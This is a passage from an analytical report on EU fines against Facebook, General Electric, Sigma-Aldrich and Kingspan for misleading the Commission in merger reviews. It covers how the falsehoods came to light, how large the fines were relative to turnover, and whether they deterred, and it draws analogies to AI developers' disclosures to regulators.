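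The court took a similar approach in *Thompson v. United States*, a 2025 case on statements to lenders and bank regulators. Patrick Thompson had told officials he had borrowed $110,000 from a failed bank, when his loans came to $219,000, according to The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* notes that Justice Samuel Alito stressed the role of context, which can determine whether a statement is false or only misleading, so the American rule does not protect every evasive answer.

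The two systems differ partly because perjury can lead to prison, whereas the Merger Regulation states that its fines are not criminal. But Burger's opinion also contains a reason to be stricter with written submissions. He noted in a footnote that fraud law, unlike perjury law, punishes people who create a false impression from true statements, because they usually select and arrange the statements themselves. A witness answers whatever the lawyer asks, but a company writing a merger notification or an AI developer writing a risk report has weeks to choose its words.

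*Just How Honest Does One Have to be with the Commission?* (Vande Walle, 2022) concludes that the Sigma-Aldrich decision leaves very little room for evasive answers. Vande Walle, a law professor, worked in the Commission's competition department during part of the case but was not directly involved in it. However, the definition of "misleading" is largely the Commission's own. The Commission acknowledged in 2021 that the EU courts had not defined the term precisely in this context.

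### Revoking an approval

The Commission may also revoke its approval of a merger under Articles 6(3)(a) and 8(6)(a) of the regulation. The first applies to approvals after the initial review, and the second to approvals after an in-depth investigation. In both cases, the Commission may revoke the approval only if it was based on incorrect information for which one of the companies is responsible, or if the companies obtained it by deceit.

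The Commission can revoke an approval that depended on incorrect information if a company was responsible for the error. Unlike for a fine, it need not prove negligence. But it can impose a fine even if the approval did not depend on the incorrect information. It had no such grounds to revoke its approval of General Electric's merger, because it had the correct facts before it approved the deal.

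After a revocation, the Commission can examine the merger again without the normal deadlines. If it then prohibits a merger that has already taken place, it can order the companies to separate. For most companies, separation would be far worse than a fine of 1% of turnover. It would also be drastic for everyone else, since by then the companies may have combined their staff, closed factories and moved customers to new contracts.

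The Commission appears to have used its power of revocation at least once, in 1999, after the French drug makers Sanofi and Synthélabo left part of their business out of their notification. It considered revocation again in 2016, when it told Merck, the buyer of Sigma-Aldrich, that it was investigating under both Article 6(3)(a) and Article 14(1). Merck still owned Sigma-Aldrich when the Commission imposed the fine five years later.

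### How the Commission sets the amount

The regulation requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when setting a fine. In practice, the amount depends mostly on gravity. The Commission regards every false submission as serious in nature, because it cannot assess a merger without reliable facts, and an instantaneous offence has no duration to measure.

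The gravity of an infringement depends partly on whether the company acted deliberately, how important the information was and whether officials could have obtained it elsewhere. The Commission is particularly strict about hidden research projects, because usually only the company knows about them.

Companies have had little success in arguing for lower fines. General Electric apologised and admitted errors, but the Commission found no mitigating circumstances. The company had earlier declined the Commission's offer of a lower fine in return for cooperation. In a 2002 case against BP, by contrast, the Commission gave the company credit for accepting the facts.

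The Commission has not published a formula for turning these considerations into an amount. Its guidelines for cartel fines, by contrast, start from a company's sales in the affected market. In the General Electric and Sigma-Aldrich decisions, it discussed the seriousness of the conduct at length, mentioned the need to punish and deter, and named a figure. Sigma-Aldrich argued that its fine should be a smaller share of turnover than the fines in earlier cases, but the Commission replied that its past fines do not bind it. Vande Walle found no explanation in the decision of why Sigma-Aldrich paid much less than Facebook or General Electric.

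The Commission counted each set of questions that Sigma-Aldrich had answered falsely as a separate infringement, three in all, but imposed a single fine without dividing the amount among them.

The European Commission both investigates and decides these cases. General Electric complained that the officials who had reviewed its merger were now judging their own diligence. The Commission answered that keeping the same team saved time, that other departments checked the team's work and that the commissioners took the final decision. A company that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the EU courts.

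## How were false merger submissions discovered?

Between 2017 and 2021, the European Commission fined Facebook, General Electric and Sigma-Aldrich for misleading it about mergers. Officials learned the truth about Sigma-Aldrich from a company that had bought part of its business, and about General Electric from a customer that probably did not mean to accuse anyone. Facebook seems to have revealed its own falsehood in a paper about features it was planning. Officials did not find any of the three falsehoods by checking the company's filing.

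### Facebook and WhatsApp

In August 2014 Facebook notified the Commission that it wanted to buy WhatsApp. Officials needed to know whether Facebook could combine the users of the two services into one much larger network, which would require automatically matching WhatsApp accounts to Facebook users. Outsiders told the Commission that this kind of integration would be relatively easy, according to Mondaq's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information in WhatsApp review*.

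On 18 September the Commission asked Facebook, in a request for information, whether it could match accounts automatically. Facebook answered five days later that it could not do so reliably, as it had already stated in its notification. The Commission approved the merger on 3 October.

The European Commission's press release *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) gives the usual account of the discovery. In August 2016, WhatsApp changed its terms of service so that it could link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. Users who objected had to opt out. *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, points out that such a system works only if the company can match accounts automatically and reliably. The Commission later found that this was already technically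 possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it.

The Commission was already investigating before WhatsApp announced the change. The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, written by the official who checks that companies under investigation get a fair procedure, gives the dates. On 30 June 2016 Facebook sent the Commission a paper saying that its planned product improvements relied on a form of user matching that was "not widely available in 2014". Four weeks later the Commission formally demanded information and told Facebook that its 2014 answers might have been misleading. Facebook handed over internal documents on 8 and 12 August.

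The paper is the first event in the hearing officer's chronology, though he does not say that it caused the investigation. Its wording would have made a careful reader suspicious, because describing a technique as not widely available implies that it exists. Facebook was about to launch features that would show everyone it could match accounts, so it probably had little choice about raising the subject.

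The Commission concluded that Facebook had been "at least negligent". Facebook's staff knew that matching was possible, and the company knew that the question mattered to the review. In March 2017, Facebook accepted that its information had been incorrect or misleading and that it had acted negligently. A spokesman told reporters that the errors "were not intentional", according to the news site TechCentral. That finding of negligence does not settle whether anybody lied, and the Commission had little reason to pursue the question once Facebook had admitted negligence.

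The false answer did not affect the approval, because officials had also analysed the case in which Facebook could match accounts and had concluded that the merger would still not harm competition. A regulator can protect itself in this way against an answer it cannot check, but if its decision depends on the answer, it still has to find out whether the answer is true.

### General Electric and LM Wind

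General Electric made offshore wind turbines and wanted to buy LM Wind Power, the only independent manufacturer of turbine blades. The Commission had to consider whether General Electric might then refuse to sell blades to rival turbine makers. The answer depended partly on which turbines General Electric would be selling in a few years. Offshore wind farms take about five years to build after the contract is awarded, so manufacturers bid for them with turbines they are still developing.

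In the Form CO, companies are asked about products they are likely to bring to market in the short or medium term, and about their research plans. General Electric's largest offshore turbine produced 6 megawatts (MW). In its notification of 11 January 2017, the company stated that it was not developing a more powerful one. It added that it was not working on an 8 MW model because, by the time it could finish one, most customers would want 10 MW or more. It also described its competitors' plans in some detail, including a possible 15 MW turbine that was unlikely to reach the market before 2025.

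A General Electric team was developing a 12 MW turbine under the name Project Vera. On 21 and 23 December 2016, about three weeks before the notification, the company had written to potential customers offering its new turbine. One letter gave the end of March 2017 as the commercial release date. The statement about the 8 MW model, which General Electric was not building, may well have been true, but it drew attention away from the 12 MW turbine.

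Officials had asked about larger turbines several times before the notification, and General Electric had played down its plans each time. Its lawyer wrote in November 2016 that the company had not even reached the feasibility study stage. In December it told the Commission that it had rejected an initial proposal for a new turbine internally in September, and it repeated this five times in answers to two questions. The company had indeed rejected the proposal, but it later explained that the team had received instructions on how to win approval, and the project's schedule was the same in November as in September.

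The Commission had also asked for internal documents about turbines of 7 to 12 MW. General Electric supplied four, all from September 2016 or earlier. The oldest was the most complete and included a plan to approach customers. General Electric attached a note saying the document was no longer current because the company had rejected the plan. Officials believed the note and came away with a false picture, even though they had asked the right question and received genuine documents.

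The Commission learned the truth in two steps on 20 January 2017. First, General Electric's lawyer sent it a letter about a French government grant for a prototype of more than 10 MW. The lawyer described the grant as a small share of the money the project would need. The letter was dated 19 December, before General Electric submitted its notification, which did not mention the grant.

Later that day, a customer wrote to the Commission unprompted. It had been in touch with officials about the merger of the turbine makers Siemens and Gamesa, which the Commission was reviewing at the same time. The customer explained that General Electric had shown it the company's technology and plans, and that it now saw General Electric as a bidder for its future projects. In the passage the Commission quotes, the customer recommends General Electric. It may not have known that the company had told officials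 something different.

On 27 January the Commission asked General Electric about its contacts with customers, and officials received the letters three days later. On 1 February they warned the company that they might investigate it for supplying false information, and it withdrew its notification the next day. By 10 February a second request had produced more than 350 internal documents. The Commission approved the merger in March, based on a corrected filing.

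The Commission called the customer's intervention "coincidental" and thought it would probably not have discovered the error otherwise. There is some reason to doubt this, because by mid-January officials had already asked General Electric to analyse what would happen if it did develop a larger turbine, and news of the grant might have led to further questions. But the company had an explanation ready for the grant, as it had for the four documents, and officials had accepted such explanations before.

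The Commission originally alleged that General Electric had acted intentionally or at least negligently. In its final decision, it found only negligence.

### Sigma-Aldrich and the bottle cap

Merck, a German chemicals and drugs company, agreed in 2014 to buy Sigma-Aldrich, an American supplier of laboratory chemicals. The two companies competed closely in Europe in solvents and in inorganics, a group of chemicals used in laboratory tests. To win approval, they offered to sell most of Sigma-Aldrich's European solvents and inorganics business.

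The Commission asked competitors and customers whether a buyer could run that business successfully. Several replied that the buyer would need its research projects and research agreements. One pointed out that Sigma-Aldrich's site at Buchs in Switzerland did a lot of research and product development for one of the brands on sale. On 29 May 2015 officials asked which assets the companies intended to keep, and on 2 June they asked about research agreements and staff.

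Sigma-Aldrich did not mention iCap in its answers. iCap, a bottle cap with an electronic memory, connected a bottle of chemicals to a laboratory instrument and reduced the risk of contamination. The company had been developing it at Buchs under a 2011 contract with Metrohm, a Swiss instrument maker. Sigma-Aldrich is unlikely to have forgotten the project, since iCap appeared in papers for a board committee in 2013 and 2014, and staff were preparing to launch it at a trade fair in 2016.

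The European Commission's *Case M.8181 Merck / Sigma-Aldrich (Art. 14(1) proc.)* (2021) traces the internal discussion in detail. At 4:51 pm on 5 June, the Commission proposed a clause that would transfer all research related to the business to the buyer. At 5:30 pm someone at Sigma-Aldrich asked colleagues whether this raised any concerns, and an hour later one of them replied with a list of projects that included iCap. Staff held a call that evening, to which they had invited three outside lawyers. During the call, one participant wrote to a colleague that the research question was "a bit sticky". Afterwards the person who had written the list sent round a new version, which listed iCap under "new technology" rather than "new product pipeline".

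On 8 June the company told the Commission that it had no "formal" research agreements for its "current" products. The same day, the companies sent back the Commission's clause, narrowed to cover only research related "solely or predominantly" to the business they were selling. The Commission objected, and the companies agreed to license other new products to the buyer. A Sigma-Aldrich employee told colleagues that they had lost the argument, but that the clause still referred to new products and so "should be ok".

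The plan depended on treating iCap as packaging, so that it would not count as a product. In July an employee wrote that the company had tried to keep research out of the sale, and had succeeded "by always referring to product R&D". In August another employee wrote that the company had deliberately kept out iCap and similar projects. In November an outside engineering firm that worked on the cap advised promoting it as innovative packaging, to avoid a discussion with Honeywell, the American company buying the business.

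Yet the Commission had told the companies in May that packaging mattered to customers and that the sale should include any related know-how. When officials later asked why iCap had been left out of the sale, Merck argued that the final terms covered only packaging already in use and research on new products. On that reading, neither category covered iCap, an unfinished packaging project.

Several people outside the company could have noticed iCap earlier. In April 2015 Sigma-Aldrich gave the Commission 66 internal documents about competition in laboratory chemicals. Two, a draft and the final version of the same presentation, mentioned iCap among the next steps in the company's strategy for solvents. The patent application was public, and a German packaging magazine had reported on it by early May. In the contract of sale, the companies listed the application, titled "Closure for a container",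 among the assets Honeywell would not receive. An employee had urged them to list it, fearing that Honeywell would later say it should have been part of the sale.

A monitoring trustee, an independent firm that supervised the sale, concluded in November 2015 that the sale met the agreed terms. Honeywell took over the business on 15 December. Less than two months later it was arguing with Merck about iCap, a project Honeywell considered vital to the business. On 10 February 2016 the trustee told the Commission what Honeywell had found.

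The Commission concluded that Sigma-Aldrich had acted "intentionally or at least negligently". It went further than it had with Facebook by finding that the company had given false information as part of a strategy to avoid disclosing iCap. Sigma-Aldrich replied that it had disclosed the project in its presentations and in the list of excluded assets, and that officials had asked about research late and under time pressure. The Commission rejected these arguments, and the emails make it hard to believe that the omission was an oversight.

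The Commission took far longer to prove the case than to discover it. It asked for about 200,000 documents, and Merck claimed that lawyer-client confidentiality protected more than 43,000 of them, but gave up many of these claims when officials challenged them. In late 2018 the Commission was allowed to inspect 7,980 documents still in dispute, and it picked out 15 that it wanted to use. Merck waived confidentiality, partly or fully, for four of these. The fine came in May 2021, more than five years after Honeywell's complaint.

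In the meantime, the business Honeywell had bought to compete with Merck lacked a technology it should have had from the start. Sigma-Aldrich and Metrohm licensed the technology to Honeywell in October 2016, about a year after the sale, and amended the license that December. The delay also hurt Metrohm, whose chief executive complained to the Commission that the investigation was delaying the launch of one version of the cap.

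### Earlier and later cases

The Commission has rarely used its power to fine companies for misleading it about mergers, Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017) notes. Before Facebook, there were five such cases under an older version of the merger rules:

- Sanofi/Synthélabo, a merger of drug makers (1999)
- KLM/Martinair, a merger of airlines (1999)
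- Deutsche Post/trans-o-flex, a merger of delivery companies (1999)
- BP/Erdölchemie, a merger in petrochemicals (2002)
- Tetra Laval/Sidel, a merger in drinks packaging (2004)

The European Commission cites all five cases as legal precedents in its General Electric decision but says little about how officials learned the truth. The BP case may be an exception to the modern pattern. The false information concerned one of many products in the notification, and BP did not dispute "the facts discovered by the Commission". Officials may have found the error themselves, although the phrase would also fit a case in which someone tipped them off.

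The Commission has opened at least two investigations since it fined Sigma-Aldrich. In 2022 it began to examine whether Kingspan, an Irish insulation manufacturer, had misled it about a plan to buy the Slovenian rival Trimo. Kingspan had already abandoned the purchase. In 2025 the Commission opened a case against the investment firm KKR over its purchase of NetCo, Telecom Italia's fixed-line network, which the Commission had approved the year before. Officials only suspect false answers in these two cases, so neither yet counts as a discovered falsehood.

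### Did document checks fail?

The detection route, meaning the way in which a false submission becomes known, was different in each of the three modern cases.

| Case | Detection route | Time from first false filing or answer to discovery | Was the merger review still open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook/WhatsApp | Probably Facebook's own paper about planned features | About 22 months | No |
| General Electric/LM Wind | Unprompted letter from a customer | 9 days (12 weeks from the first draft with the same statement) | Yes |
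| Sigma-Aldrich | Complaint by the buyer of the divested business, passed on by the monitoring trustee | About 8 months | No |

Checking the first round of documents did not expose the false statements by General Electric and Sigma-Aldrich, for different reasons. General Electric chose which documents to send and told officials how to read them. Sigma-Aldrich sent documents that mentioned iCap, but officials had requested them to understand the competition, before they had any reason to look for research projects, so a passing reference to a bottle cap would have meant little to them.

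In both the General Electric and Sigma-Aldrich cases, an outsider raised the suspicion, and the company's own documents proved it once officials knew what to look for. General Electric produced letters that contradicted its notification within three days of being asked a specific question about customers. In the Sigma-Aldrich case, emails showed how staff had used the word "product" to keep iCap out of the sale.

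The Facebook case is weaker evidence about document checks, because the documents described in the hearing officer's report arrived after the Commission had become suspicious. But it does show the limits of asking outsiders. In 2014 several of them correctly thought that Facebook could integrate the two networks, but they could hardly prove it without access to Facebook's systems. The informants who made a difference in the other two cases knew a specific fact at first hand. One was the customer to whom General Electric had offered a turbine, and the other was Honeywell, which was running a business without a technology it needed.

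Employees also knew such facts, and quite a few at Sigma-Aldrich discussed iCap in writing. But the Commission does not mention a whistleblower in its account of any of the three cases.

### The cases that nobody sees

The table lists only falsehoods that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how often companies mislead the Commission without being caught. The detection probability is the share of false submissions that the Commission discovers and proves. The Commission proved three modern cases, but the total number of false submissions in those years is unknown. It caught three out of four if only one other company misled it, but one in a hundred if 297 others did. The record of fines is compatible with either figure because the Commission reviews several hundred mergers a year.

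The falsehoods that were discovered are also unlikely to be typical. All three concerned technology that a company intended to bring to market. Facebook could not launch its new features without showing that it could match accounts, and General Electric could not sell a turbine without telling customers about it. Sigma-Aldrich planned to present iCap at a trade fair, where Honeywell would surely have seen it. A company that hid an unfavorable internal forecast, or a project that it later dropped, would run much less risk of being exposed by later events. The same is true of an AI developer that leaves a worrying test result out of a report, because a test result is not a product that it has to bring to market.

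A second bias, in the opposite direction, makes document checks look worse than they are. Companies usually send the Commission drafts before they formally notify a merger, and officials ask questions about them. If an official notices that a draft contradicts an internal document, the company can correct it before filing the final version. The Commission did not treat General Electric's false drafts as offences in themselves, so an error corrected at this stage will normally not lead to a fine, and the most effective checks may not appear in the record of fines.

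More cases of the same kind would not solve either problem. Tax authorities face a similar difficulty with evasion, and some estimate how much occurs by auditing randomly chosen tax returns, including those that nobody suspects. A regulator could likewise take a small random sample of old submissions, demand the internal files behind them, and compare the two.

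## How large were the EU fines, and did they deter?

The European Commission has fined four companies for misleading it about mergers since the current Merger Regulation took effect in 2004. The fines ranged from €7.5 million to €110 million, and each was less than 0.5% of the company's yearly turnover. It is unclear whether the fines deterred other companies from misleading the Commission. Kingspan did so in 2021, after the fines on Facebook and General Electric, but there are too few cases to show whether misleading filings have become rarer.

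### Four fines in proportion

The investigation of Kingspan, the Irish insulation manufacturer, ended on 8 October 2026 with a fine of €40 million. The Commission found four infringements, all at least negligent, and set €10 million for each, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026). Kingspan had given officials incorrect or misleading information on these subjects:

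- how it tracked the use of its insulating panels compared with other products
- whether it had data on the bids it had won and lost
- how far its board members were involved in acquisitions
- its research and development

The other three companies had hidden a technology, but Kingspan's answer was about evidence, in this case bidding data. An AI developer would do something similar if it misled the AI Office about which test records it held.

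The table compares the four fines. The cap is 1% of turnover.

| Company and year of fine | Fine | Share of turnover | Share of cap | Infringements | Share of turnover per infringement | Share of deal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | €110 million | 0.44% | 44% | 2 | 0.22% | 0.6% |
| General Electric, 2019 | €52 million | 0.05% | 5% | 1 | 0.05% | about 3.5% |
| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021 | €7.5 million | 0.36% | 36% | 3 | 0.12% | 0.05% |
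| Kingspan, 2026 | €40 million | about 0.47% | about 47% | 4 | about 0.12% | purchase abandoned |

General Electric's figures show how the percentages work. The European Commission put the company's 2018 turnover at €102.976 billion.

- Share of turnover: €52 million ÷ €102,976 million = 0.0505%, or about 0.05%
- Cap: 1% of €102,976 million = €1,029.76 million
- Share of cap: €52 million ÷ €1,029.76 million = 5.05%, or about 5%

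The Commission could therefore have fined General Electric more than €1 billion, but it imposed €52 million, a twentieth of that. The company took in €52 million in revenue about every four and a half hours. The fine added about 3.5% to the $1.65 billion that General Electric had agreed to pay for LM Wind.

Fortune (2017) put the cap on Facebook's fine at $276 million, based on the company's 2016 results. *EU Fines Facebook Over 'Misleading' WhatsApp Deal* (Roe, 2017) reported a fine of $122 million, which is 44% of the cap. Facebook had bought WhatsApp for $19 billion, so the fine was 0.6% of the price.

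Sigma-Aldrich paid the least in euros, but relative to turnover its fine was seven times General Electric's. Sigma-Aldrich's turnover was €2.096 billion in 2014, the last year for which it reported separate figures, so its fine was capped at about €21 million. The fine was tiny compared with the $17 billion Merck paid for the company, but the false answers concerned only the business sold to Honeywell for €105 million, and the fine was about 7% of that price.

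Merck, which has owned Sigma-Aldrich since 2015, had a turnover of about €17.5 billion in 2020, and the fine was only 0.04% of that. The European Commission had originally accused Merck too, but dropped it from the case in 2020. Vande Walle suspects that only Sigma-Aldrich had the relevant information. The Commission then compared the fine with Sigma-Aldrich's own turnover rather than the whole group's.

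Kingspan's percentages use its 2024 turnover of about €8.6 billion. The year that legally counts is 2025, which would change them slightly.

If the cap applies to each infringement separately, the Commission has used even less of its power to fine than the table suggests. Facebook would have faced a maximum of 2% of turnover for its two infringements and paid 22% of that maximum. Kingspan would have paid about 12% of its maximum.

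### From €50,000 to 1% of turnover

Under the older merger rules, the maximum fine was €50,000, however large the company. Facebook's turnover in 2016 was about that much per minute. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the drug maker Sanofi paid the maximum in 1999. The Commission could impose more than one fine if it found several infringements, but the totals still stayed at about €100,000 or less.

The 2004 regulation replaced the fixed maximum with 1% of turnover. For a company of Facebook's size in 2016, this raised the maximum about 5,000-fold, to some €250 million. But the Commission did not use the new power until 2017, so for 13 years companies had no example of a large fine. Facebook, Sigma-Aldrich and General Electric all gave their false answers in that period.

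### Why the next fine is hard to predict

The fines did not match how serious the Commission considered each case. It called Sigma-Aldrich's infringements "particularly grave", a description Vande Walle notes it had not used in earlier cases of this kind, and found that the company had followed a strategy to hide iCap. Facebook admitted only negligence and cooperated, yet it paid almost twice as large a share of its turnover per infringement as Sigma-Aldrich did.

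General Electric's percentage was low partly because the Commission took into account the value of the deal and the size of the relevant business compared with the whole company. Offshore wind was a small part of a group that also made jet engines and medical scanners. But Sigma-Aldrich also had low sales in the affected markets, and the Commission did not say it had lowered Sigma-Aldrich's fine for that reason.

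Sigma-Aldrich argued that its fine should reflect the value of iCap, the technology it had hidden, and that this value was negligible. The Commission disagreed that the value was negligible and compared it with the price Honeywell had paid for the business. Both the company's estimate and the Commission's figure are redacted in the published decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fine was larger than what Sigma-Aldrich expected to earn by keeping iCap.

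The number of infringements the Commission will count is also hard to predict. Facebook made the same false claim in its notification and in a later answer, and the Commission counted two infringements. General Electric repeated its claim in several parts of one notification, and the Commission counted one. Kingspan's four infringements each concerned a different subject. An AI developer that put one false test result into a model report and then repeated it in reply to a request could face one fine or two.

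The four fines ranged from €5 million to about €47 million per €10 billion of turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would pay about €10 million at General Electric's rate and €93 million at Kingspan's. The AI Act would allow €600 million, but the merger fines give little idea of how much of that the Commission would impose. For a developer that belongs to a large group, such as Google, the Commission might follow its approach to General Electric and reduce the fine because most of the group's turnover comes from other businesses.

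KKR may be the next company fined. On 19 October 2026 the Commission sent it formal objections over information it gave during its purchase of the Italian network NetCo, a deal that Telecompaper's *EU charges KKR with providing 'incorrect or misleading' information during NetCo buy* values at €22 billion. The suspect information concerns the terms of existing long-term agreements on wholesale access to the network, according to Morningstar's *KKR Sent Formal Objection by EU Over Information Provided in NetCo Deal* (2026). Those terms mattered because rival internet providers use the network to reach their customers, as The Brussels Times' *EU accuses US firm of misleading data in key telecom merger probe* (2026) explains. The objections are preliminary, and KKR can contest them. Any fine would be hard to estimate, partly because KKR controls many companies whose turnover may count towards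 the cap.

Some uncertainty about the size of a fine may help to deter companies, because a company that knew the exact fine for a false answer could compare it with the expected profit. But the Commission has never imposed a fine of more than 0.5% of turnover, so a company that plans from past cases will expect to pay far less than the law allows.

### What cooperation is worth

Facebook received a lower fine because it admitted the infringement and gave up its rights to see the European Commission's file and to have an oral hearing. The Commission said this had made its investigation more efficient, but did not give the size of the reduction in its announcement. Less than five months passed between the Commission's formal objections and the fine. The same stages took from 2017 to 2021 in the case against Sigma-Aldrich, which disputed the accusations.

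General Electric could have had a reduction too, but it turned down the fine range and discount that the commissioners had approved. It later complained that the commissioners would still have those figures in mind when they set the final amount. The Commission replied that the ordinary procedure had started afresh and the earlier figures no longer applied.

The offer to General Electric is not public, so it is impossible to say whether refusing it was a mistake. The company did not do badly compared with the others, since the Commission dropped the allegation of intent and imposed the smallest of the four fines relative to turnover. Companies that look at this record may doubt that cooperation leads to a better outcome.

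Sigma-Aldrich and Merck also asked for a lower fine, saying they had reduced the number of documents they wanted to keep confidential and corrected an unrelated error in the list of products for sale. They also cited Sigma-Aldrich's free licence of iCap to Honeywell. The Commission refused because, in its view, the companies had answered some requests late or incompletely, made implausible confidentiality claims and granted the licence only after learning of the investigation. The Commission can lower a fine when companies actively help it prove the case, but not when they merely comply with their legal duties.

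A case outside merger control shows more clearly how much such help can reduce a fine. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances, an American maker of scents and flavourings, €15.9 million because, during an inspection, an employee had deleted messages exchanged with a competitor. The Commission had halved the fine because the company cooperated.

### False answers outside merger control

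The Commission can also fine companies up to 1% of turnover for false or incomplete answers in investigations of cartels and other restrictions of competition. It first fined companies for an incomplete answer in September 2025, when Eurofield and its former parent company, Unanime Sport, were fined €172,000. The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) explains that the case arose from an investigation of the market for artificial sports turf, and that the companies had cooperated.

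Previously, the Commission usually treated such conduct as a reason to increase the fine for the underlying offence, according to an article on the legal site LexBlog. Under that approach, a company that misled officials but turned out not to have joined a cartel would pay nothing. The Commission now increasingly imposes separate fines for procedural offences, though it cannot fine a company separately for a false answer and also increase the fine for the underlying offence because of it.

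National authorities in the EU impose similar fines. In July 2025 the Italian competition authority fined the airline Ryanair €1.34 million for providing inaccurate and incomplete information, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission investigate companies that receive money from non-EU governments, caps fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers at the same 1%. It has applied only since July 2023, so it is too new to have a record comparable to that of merger control.

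### Did companies become more truthful?

Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, called the Facebook fine "proportionate and deterrent" on the day the Commission announced it. She was stating an expectation, since no other company could have reacted yet. The Commission offered no evidence of deterrence in its later decisions against General Electric and Sigma-Aldrich either. When Vestager's successor, Teresa Ribera, announced the Eurofield fine, she warned that the Commission "will not hesitate to pursue similar cases", which may make companies more careful but is not evidence that it has done so.

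Facebook misled the Commission in 2014, Sigma-Aldrich in 2015 and General Electric in January 2017, all before the Commission fined Facebook in May 2017. The later fines on General Electric and Sigma-Aldrich therefore do not show that the first fine failed to deter. But General Electric filed its false notification three weeks after the Commission had formally accused Facebook, and that accusation evidently did not make General Electric check its own answers properly.

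Kingspan is a better test of deterrence because it notified its planned purchase in March 2021, after the Commission had fined Facebook and General Electric a total of €162 million. Those fines did not stop Kingspan, which had a good deal to lose, from misleading officials on four subjects. If the Commission proves its case against KKR, that will be a second example, from 2024.

The number of cases per year also shows little change. The Commission has proved three cases of misleading information from the 13 years between May 2004 and May 2017, or 0.23 a year. From the nine and a half years since then, it has proved one and alleged another, or 0.21 a year if both count. These numbers are too small to rule out a large effect. If the fines had halved the rate, the expected number of cases since 2017 would be about 1.1, with a 30% chance of two or more. The later figure may also rise, because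 some recent falsehoods may not have been discovered yet.

Repeat offences provide no clearer answer. The Commission has not fined any of the four companies a second time for misleading it about a merger. This is only weak evidence that fines make companies more careful, because the sample is very small and a second offence could go undetected. KKR agreed in 2026 to pay $250 million over repeated violations of American merger-filing rules, as Law360's *KKR To Pay 'Record' $250M To End DOJ Merger Notice Suit* reports. The KKR statements that the EU is investigating date from 2024, before that penalty, so they cannot show that the penalty failed to deter.

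Lawyers noticed the fines. In *EU Commission enforces obligation to provide correct and complete information*, the law firm CMS urges merging companies to take great care to submit accurate and complete information, and warns of painful fines. Such advice could lead companies to search their files more thoroughly or ask engineers to check what lawyers have written. But law firms have a commercial reason to stress the danger, and their advice does not show what clients did.

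Even if filings have improved since 2017, the fines may not be the reason. At about the same time, the Commission began to demand far more internal documents in difficult cases. Officials examined 2.7 million of them before approving Bayer's purchase of Monsanto in March 2018. A company that expects officials to read its emails has a reason to answer truthfully, whatever the size of the fine. The Commission also revised its notification forms in 2023, which makes it harder to compare filings from before and after.

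### The complaint about over-disclosure

Fines could also make filings worse. Lawyers complain that companies have to disclose too much because they cannot know which omitted facts officials will later consider important. Sending everything is safest, but it is expensive for the company and gives officials more to read.

Vande Walle considers the Sigma-Aldrich decision good news for companies and lawyers who share information generously, because it shows that they are not at a disadvantage in the end. If evasive answers went unpunished, honest companies would give up assets that less scrupulous ones could keep.

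The four cases also give companies little reason to send documents indiscriminately. Sigma-Aldrich and General Electric answered specific questions falsely, and extra attachments would not have excused either company.

The complaint is stronger when the question is vague. An AI developer that has to describe "all significant risks" must guess which risks the regulator will consider significant, and may well bury the important ones among hundreds of others. A request for every score on a named biology test, including scores from earlier versions of the model, would be much easier to answer fully.

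### Compliance or non-detection

The Commission received 384 merger notifications in 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*. It has received roughly 7,500 since May 2004, so the four fines amount to about one for every 1,900 notifications.

One explanation is that almost all companies tell the truth. Most have little reason to lie, because their mergers are harmless. In 2025 the Commission approved 97% of cases without requiring the companies to sell or change anything. Companies that buy others regularly, and the law firms that represent them, also need officials to trust them in the next case.

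The other explanation is that the Commission misses most false filings, which is plausible because it has relied so heavily on outsiders to reveal them. The absence of fines between 2004 and 2017 is also weak evidence that companies were honest in those years, since Facebook and Sigma-Aldrich were among those that misled the Commission.

Both explanations may be partly right. Companies with harmless mergers may almost always tell the truth, while those with something to hide may mislead officials fairly often. The fair comparison would then be with the mergers that worried the Commission, not with all 7,500. If 3% of the 324 decisions in 2025 involved remedies, that was about ten cases. Two false filings among those ten would be a serious problem, but they would be hard to notice among all 384 notifications.

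Random audits could show which explanation is closer to the truth. If officials compared 300 past notifications with the companies' internal documents and found nothing false, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 notifications contained a falsehood that such documents would reveal. They would do best to concentrate on mergers where the companies had a strong motive to mislead.

Measuring the effect of the fines would take many more audits. If 4% of filings were misleading before 2017 and the fines reduced this to 2%, officials would need to audit more than 1,100 filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Old documents may also have disappeared, so the Commission would have done better to start such audits before it imposed the first large fine. The AI Office can still do this, because it has not yet fined any developer.

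A cheaper method would be to record every false statement that officials find, including those that companies correct in draft, and how each was found. Suppose that in one year document checks uncovered ten falsehoods and complaints uncovered eight, with two found both ways. Complaints would then have uncovered a fifth of the falsehoods found by document checks. If they uncovered the same share of all falsehoods, the total would be about 40, of which the Commission had found 16. The estimate would be too low if obvious falsehoods were more likely to be found both ways. It would still be more useful than a count of fines, because it would include falsehoods that neither method had uncovered.

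## How large must a fine be to make honesty pay?

A fine makes honesty pay if a company expects lying to cost it more than telling the truth. Consider an AI developer with a yearly turnover of €10 billion that would lose €1 billion by telling the truth about a dangerous model. If it would lose the same €1 billion when caught lying, the AI Act's maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €300 million, is large enough only if the Commission discovers and proves at least 77% of such lies. If the lie comes out too late for the developer to lose the €1 billion, the fine is too small even if the Commission catches every liar.

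### Becker's model of crime

The usual starting point is an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law if they expect to gain more that way than by using their time and money differently. An offender who gains Y, and who faces a punishment worth f with probability p, has an expected utility of

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

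where U describes how much the offender values each sum of money. For people who care only about the average outcome, crime pays if Y is greater than p × f. A driver who saves €5 by not paying for parking breaks even if the fine is €50 and inspectors catch one driver in ten.

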